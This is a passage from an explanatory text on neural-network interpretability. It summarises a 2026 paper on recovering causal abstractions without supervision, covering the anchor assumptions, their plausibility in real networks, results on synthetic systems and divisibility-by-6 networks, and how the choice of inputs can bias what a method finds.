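Sparse autoencoders learn directions that reproduce activations efficiently, but their training doesn't check whether those directions form a causal model of the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a researcher can recover high-level variables and their connections from measurements of the low-level system alone.

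The central assumption is that neurons influence one another only through a small number of factors. Each factor is calculated from some neurons and then affects others. For example, suppose neurons 1 to 3 affect neurons 4 to 6 through two factors, *K* and *B*. Neuron 1 contributes only to *K*, neuron 3 only to *B*, and neuron 2 to both. *K* affects neurons 4 and 5, and *B* affects neurons 5 and 6. A researcher who can establish only which neurons affect which others will obtain this table:

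| | Affects neuron 4 | Affects neuron 5 | Affects neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Neuron 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Neuron 3 | no | yes | yes |

The factors can be read from the table. Neurons 1 and 3 each contribute to only one factor, so each neuron's row shows exactly what its factor affects. Saulus and colleagues call these neurons anchors. The row for neuron 2 combines the other two. Neurons 4 and 6 are anchors on the other side, because only one factor affects each of them. If every factor has an anchor on both sides, the connections between neurons and factors are unique, apart from the order in which the factors are listed. Without anchors, the connections may not be unique. If neurons 1 to 3 all contributed to both factors, every entry in the table would be "yes", and one factor would explain it as well as two.

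They also prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons, in a stricter sense than the exact transformation described earlier. The factors' values are less certain than their connections, because any reversible recoding of the values fits equally well. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, recoding can only change the factor's scale and zero point.

The proof of uniqueness also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several neurons at once and that every causal connection produces a statistical dependence. Each factor must depend on at least two neurons, and the researcher must know how many factors there are.

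### How likely real networks are to meet the assumptions

Saulus and colleagues consider anchors fairly plausible in large networks, where some neurons may contribute to only one concept even if most contribute to many. Of the networks in earlier sections, the Sokoban network had channels devoted to a single direction of movement, which might serve as anchors. In the two-neuron network that decides whether to open a door, neither neuron is an anchor, because each depends on both variables.

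Other assumptions look harder to meet. In an ordinary layer, nearly every neuron has some connection, however weak, to every neuron in the next layer. If all these connections counted, every entry in the table would be "yes", and a single factor containing the whole layer would fit. To find anything more useful, a method has to ignore connections below some strength, and someone has to choose that threshold. The neurons in a network's first layer also share a common cause, the input, which counts as an unmeasured variable unless the researcher includes it. And without random noise, one neuron's activation may be an exact function of another's, which can hide causal connections from a statistical method.

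Saulus and colleagues first tested their algorithm on artificial systems designed to have anchors. Across 13 set-ups where theory allows recovery up to scale and starting point, the factors it found had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Randomly mixing the factors still gave correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 in the set-ups where they tried it, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. The results also varied considerably between systems, even though they trained 60 versions of their model for each system and kept the best.

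They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, and searched for three factors in the activations of 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On a scale that also captures non-linear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6, 0.32 for divisibility by 3, and at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 5. Divisibility by 5, like evenness, depends only on the last digit, so the algorithm was not picking up just any property of that digit.

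The result for evenness is encouraging, but the match for divisibility by 3 is weak, and divisibility by 6 is the network's output. The weak match is also ambiguous because, as Saulus and colleagues point out, the network may solve the problem another way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only up to a million. They leave it to future work to test whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as predicted.

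The researchers gave the algorithm no information about even numbers, but they needed a list of properties to interpret what it found. They also set the number of factors to three, the number of properties in the obvious solution. The proof obtains a unique answer by restricting which causal models are allowed, so the analyst chooses assumptions instead of variables. The proof does not contradict Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which is about unrestricted alignment maps.

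### The inputs still matter

All these methods depend on the situations in which they are run. In the ordinary key-and-door room, "has key" and "the corner is empty" separate exactly the same pairs of states. If both are on the list, decision-relevant selection chooses between them arbitrarily, and adding the second gains nothing. The analyst might then conclude that the variable left out is irrelevant. A sparse autoencoder would not separate the two either.

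Adding some rooms with the key removed would help. The agent can never leave such a room, so every action has a value of zero. "Has key" separates these states from those in which the agent is about to open the door, whereas "the corner is empty" is true in both. The selection algorithm would then have a basis for choosing "has key", but only if an analyst had thought of removing the key.

A skilled agent's own play is also a biased sample. An agent that balances a pole well rarely lets it tilt far, so few of the recorded pairs contain the distinctions it would need to recover from a bad position. With the state programs, however, the agent succeeded in 86% of household tasks in rooms that had not appeared during the search, compared with 81% in familiar rooms. The programs' variables were evidently not tied to the layout of particular rooms, although each program still applied to only one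 kind of task.
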